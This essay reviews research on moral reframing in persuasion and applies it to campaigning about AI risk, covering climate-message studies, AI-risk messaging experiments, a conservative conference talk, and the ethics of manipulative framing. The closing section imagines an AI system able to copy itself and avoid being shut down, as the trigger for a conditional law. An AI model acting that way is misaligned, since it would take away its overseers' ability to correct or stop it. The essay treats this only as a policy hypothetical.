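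People may not reframe their arguments because they don't think of it or because they dislike doing it. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla (2024), in *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, removed the first obstacle by giving 249 American liberals two ready-made messages about the environment and asking which they would present to conservatives. Of these participants, 73% chose the message written in conservative terms, mostly because they thought it would work. Those who refused it tended to say they wanted to stay true to their own values. One admitted that it might be more effective in some places but found it "too disingenuous".

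This reluctance resembles the reaction to a taboo trade-off, since the person trades some integrity for influence. It was weak in this study, where even those who refused the conservative message expected to feel only slightly bad about using it. But the participants were ordinary liberals with some concern for the environment, and a devoted campaigner might mind more. Reframing seems teachable, since Selterman, Welker and Duong (2025) found that students did it more accurately after an online course.

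### What later tests found

Later results are less encouraging. Kim, Hammond and Milfont (2023), in *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives’ Pro-Environmentalism?*, ran a preregistered replication and concluded that using the language of conservative values may not be enough to promote pro-environmentalism among conservatives. *Green and Good?* (2024), an experiment with 715 American adults, found no benefit from matching climate messages to people's values, but participants thought mismatched messages were less effective.

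Campaigners who guess people's values from their politics can easily appeal to the wrong ones. *Red, blue, and morally alike* (Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 3,455 people, in which most liberals and most conservatives had the same top value, care and compassion. Climate messages based on a person's actual top value helped modestly across the political spectrum. Messages based on a wrong guess backfired among moderates and conservatives.

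Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, also found that care has wide appeal. They measured 375 Americans' views on nine issues, then asked again a week later, after giving some of them brief arguments. Arguments from care and fairness raised agreement among both liberals and conservatives by nearly 6 points on a 200-point scale, while agreement fell by about 3 points among people who read no argument. Arguments from loyalty, authority and purity moved only conservatives. A campaigner who doesn't know her audience would therefore do better to talk about protecting people from harm than to imitate conservative speech.

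A much larger test, of climate messages, points the same way. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten messages on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none increased donations. According to ScienceUpFirst, a message about protecting the purity of American land was among the stronger ones. If it worked by matching conservative values, we would expect it to persuade Republicans more than Democrats. But the messages' effects varied little between parties, so it may simply be persuasive to both.

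Persuasive messages usually have small effects. Climate Advocacy Lab reports that the average climate message in American experiments changes the mind of about one person in 43. Joyal-Desmarais, who combined 604 experiments on matching messages to people's motives, argues that campaigners need to avoid bad matches as well as find good ones.

Few experiments check whether the effect of moral reframing lasts or changes what people do. In *Moral reframing of messages about mask-wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic*, conservatives watched videos that appealed to loyalty or liberty, and their opposition to masks was still lower a week later. But Mobayed and Sanders (2022), in *Moral Foundational Framing and Its Impact on Attitudes and Behaviours*, found some effect on British attitudes to refugees and none on behaviour.

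Who makes an argument may matter as much as the argument itself. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla point out that in one successful experiment, a fictional Democrat who defended his economic policies in conservative language also had a biography full of conservative principles. Voters may have believed he meant it. A real politician who started using patriotic language a month before an election would probably face more suspicion.

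Reframing could also make a dispute harder to settle. In *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes*, Americans read arguments about crime-surveillance technology and hiring algorithms. Moral and practical arguments against them were both persuasive, but moral arguments made readers see the issue more as a question of right and wrong, while practical arguments had the opposite effect. Since people are less willing to compromise on issues they see as moral, supporters won over by moral arguments may reject the deal their campaign eventually negotiates.

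### Talking to the public about AI

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) suggest in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners should talk less about extinction and more about harms people can picture. They showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages from a pool of 18 and asked which message in each set would be most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about extinction did worst.

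This advice differs from moral reframing because it appeals to a different harm as well as a different value. Someone who joins a campaign to protect her job has not accepted that AI could kill everyone, and she may leave if AI turns out to create jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues hope the resulting laws would help anyway. Anger about chatbots and teenage suicide, for instance, could lead to compulsory testing and independent audits that would also catch more dangerous systems. They concede that this anger could instead lead only to age limits.

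The experiment measured which messages people preferred, not whether anyone changed a belief or signed anything. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly written message could lower the whole theme's result, as happened with mental health. The winning theme also had a problem. People in the focus groups worried about their jobs but rarely thought of this as a political matter.

A message that scores low on average can also build a movement if it strongly moves a few people. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that warnings of extinction had not produced sustained mobilisation. Less than a year later, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's campaign after Jacob Coxon warned of extinction. He had just resigned from Anthropic, which may have made him more convincing than an anonymous sentence in a survey.

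### Conservatives, believers and optimists

In September 2025 the psychologist Geoffrey Miller spoke to the National Conservatism conference in Washington, which had about 1,200 registered attendees. He argued that superintelligence would ruin survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He said little about extinction because he had found many people "weirdly unconcerned" about it. He compared AI systems to immigrants who would take people's jobs and never assimilate, and warned that husbands would no longer be breadwinners. For religious listeners, he called superintelligence a "false god" and cited Pope Leo XIV's concern for human dignity and labour.

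Miller is a conservative, so he had less of a credibility problem than most AI safety campaigners would. He thought the talk went well, judging by the questions afterwards and the interest from conservative media, but nobody measured whether it changed any minds. He described AI developers as mostly liberal atheists and wanted people to treat the builders of superintelligence as traitors and apostates. This language might rally conservatives, but it would make it harder for them to work with liberals who fear the same technology.

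Miller's claims still had to be true, whatever values he appealed to. When he posted the talk on the effective altruism forum, a reader challenged his statement that the more people know about AI, the more they generally expect doom. Miller narrowed it to people who know more about AI *risks*, and the reader replied that worried people may simply be more likely to study the risks.

Campaigners need a different argument for AI optimists, many of whom care most about progress. They could argue that one disaster might set AI back for decades, as accidents did for nuclear power. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, drew on the same value by proposing to speed up inventions that favour defence, such as better protection against epidemics and cyberattacks. His proposal should appeal to optimists who want progress for its benefits, but those who regard any steering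 of technology as an insult to progress would still object.

Optimists likewise appeal to the safety camp's values when they say that slowing AI will lead to deaths that faster medical progress could have prevented. Effective altruists should find this hard to dismiss because they care about how many lives are saved. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in 2024 that AI might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten. He also warns that AI could be catastrophic, so safety-minded readers have less reason to suspect that he is ignoring the danger.

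### Whether values divide the camps

Reframing is most useful when people disagree because they hold different values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) looked for the source of disagreements about AI in Lex Fridman's podcast interviews from 2018 to 2026. They had language models break each guest's argument into stated and unstated premises, then identify where optimistic and pessimistic arguments conflicted.

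About 40% of the underlying disagreements about extinction concerned what causes what, 26% concerned forecasts, 19% current facts, and only 11% values. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and thinks people's own AI assistants will block hostile systems, as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of AI is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine, and that nobody will get a second chance after a failure.

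Disputes about jobs followed a similar pattern, but those about AI companions did not. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman does not dispute that chatbots can make people feel less lonely, but he disagrees with Eugenia Kuyda, the founder of an AI companion company, about whether a relationship with one is as good as a human relationship. About a third of the disagreements about companions were over values, though there were too few interviews to be sure that this share was higher than chance would produce.

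The method seems to extract arguments accurately, since two people checked 200 of them and had no reservations about 196. But podcast guests are not typical members of either camp. People who moralise AI also usually defend their view with practical arguments, so an analysis of what guests say could understate the role of values. It could also miss disagreement about how much risk is acceptable. For example, two guests may both abhor extinction, but only one would accept a 1% chance of it in return for curing cancer. Koçak and colleagues reply that the 2023 adversarial collaboration gave participants two months in which unstated values could emerge, and it also found that forecasts and causal beliefs mattered most.

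If they are right, reframing can win support for a policy without bringing the two sides any closer on the danger. Describing safety testing as patriotic would give LeCun no reason to expect faster progress in AI. A listener who thinks catastrophe more likely after hearing a reframed message has made a mistake, unless the message also contained evidence or led them to consider evidence they had been ignoring. This may not matter to a campaigner who only needs votes, since a senator can support safety tests for the sake of national sovereignty while thinking that extinction is very unlikely. But the coalition may split when it has to choose between a law that protects jobs and one that guards against loss of control.

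Koçak and colleagues also worry that disputes about forecasts could turn into conflicts of identity. Talks like Miller's could contribute by giving people a reason to oppose AI regardless of any forecast.

### The charge of manipulation

Critics can object that a campaigner who gives people reasons she doesn't believe herself is manipulating them. Defenders can answer that every argument emphasises something, and that explaining why an issue matters to the listener is ordinary courtesy. One of Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla's liberal participants chose the conservative message and saw nothing false in it, because not being a conservative "doesn't mean that I don't believe those things either".

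This defence works only if the campaigner believes what she says. Miller can sincerely tell Christians that superintelligence would be a false god if he sees it that way, but an atheist who said the same would be pretending. Even a sincere argument can do harm by strengthening an ugly attitude. The article that made conservatives warmer towards the Affordable Care Act described uninsured people as a source of "unclean, infected, and diseased Americans", which is unlikely to teach readers to care about the sick.

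Trippenbach and colleagues come closer to manipulation in their advice on news stories. They explain that a vivid case, such as a teenager's suicide after talking to a chatbot, can make people think such deaths are more common than they are. They then recommend using these stories regardless of how common the harm is. A campaigner could use the same story honestly by including the best estimate of how often such deaths happen. She should also be willing to tell a worried parent that she hopes the campaign will lead to laws against much larger dangers.

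### Concessions and conditional deals

The camps could also try symbolic concessions, which softened absolutists in the peace-deal experiments, whereas offers of money made them angrier. Campaigners for a pause could publicly acknowledge that patients waiting for a cure may die because of the delay. Optimists could stop dismissing warnings of extinction as propaganda. Neither side would have to change its policy. Nobody has tested whether such gestures would work in this dispute, and they may do little for people who oppose the other side because of a forecast about AI and do not feel insulted.

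Two sides that disagree about a forecast need to agree on a crux, which they can then turn into a deal without sharing any values. Suppose a law would let companies build freely for now, but require them to stop training larger models if independent testers found that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. An optimist who thinks there is a 5% chance of this within five years would expect the law to restrict companies very little. A campaigner who thinks the chance is 60% would expect the law to take effect when it was needed. Both could accept the law if they trusted the testers. A campaigner who thought the finding would come too late would have a practical reason to refuse, and so would an optimist who expected governments to abuse the power. Someone who considered the freedom to build sacred might refuse even if they were certain that the testers would never find anything.
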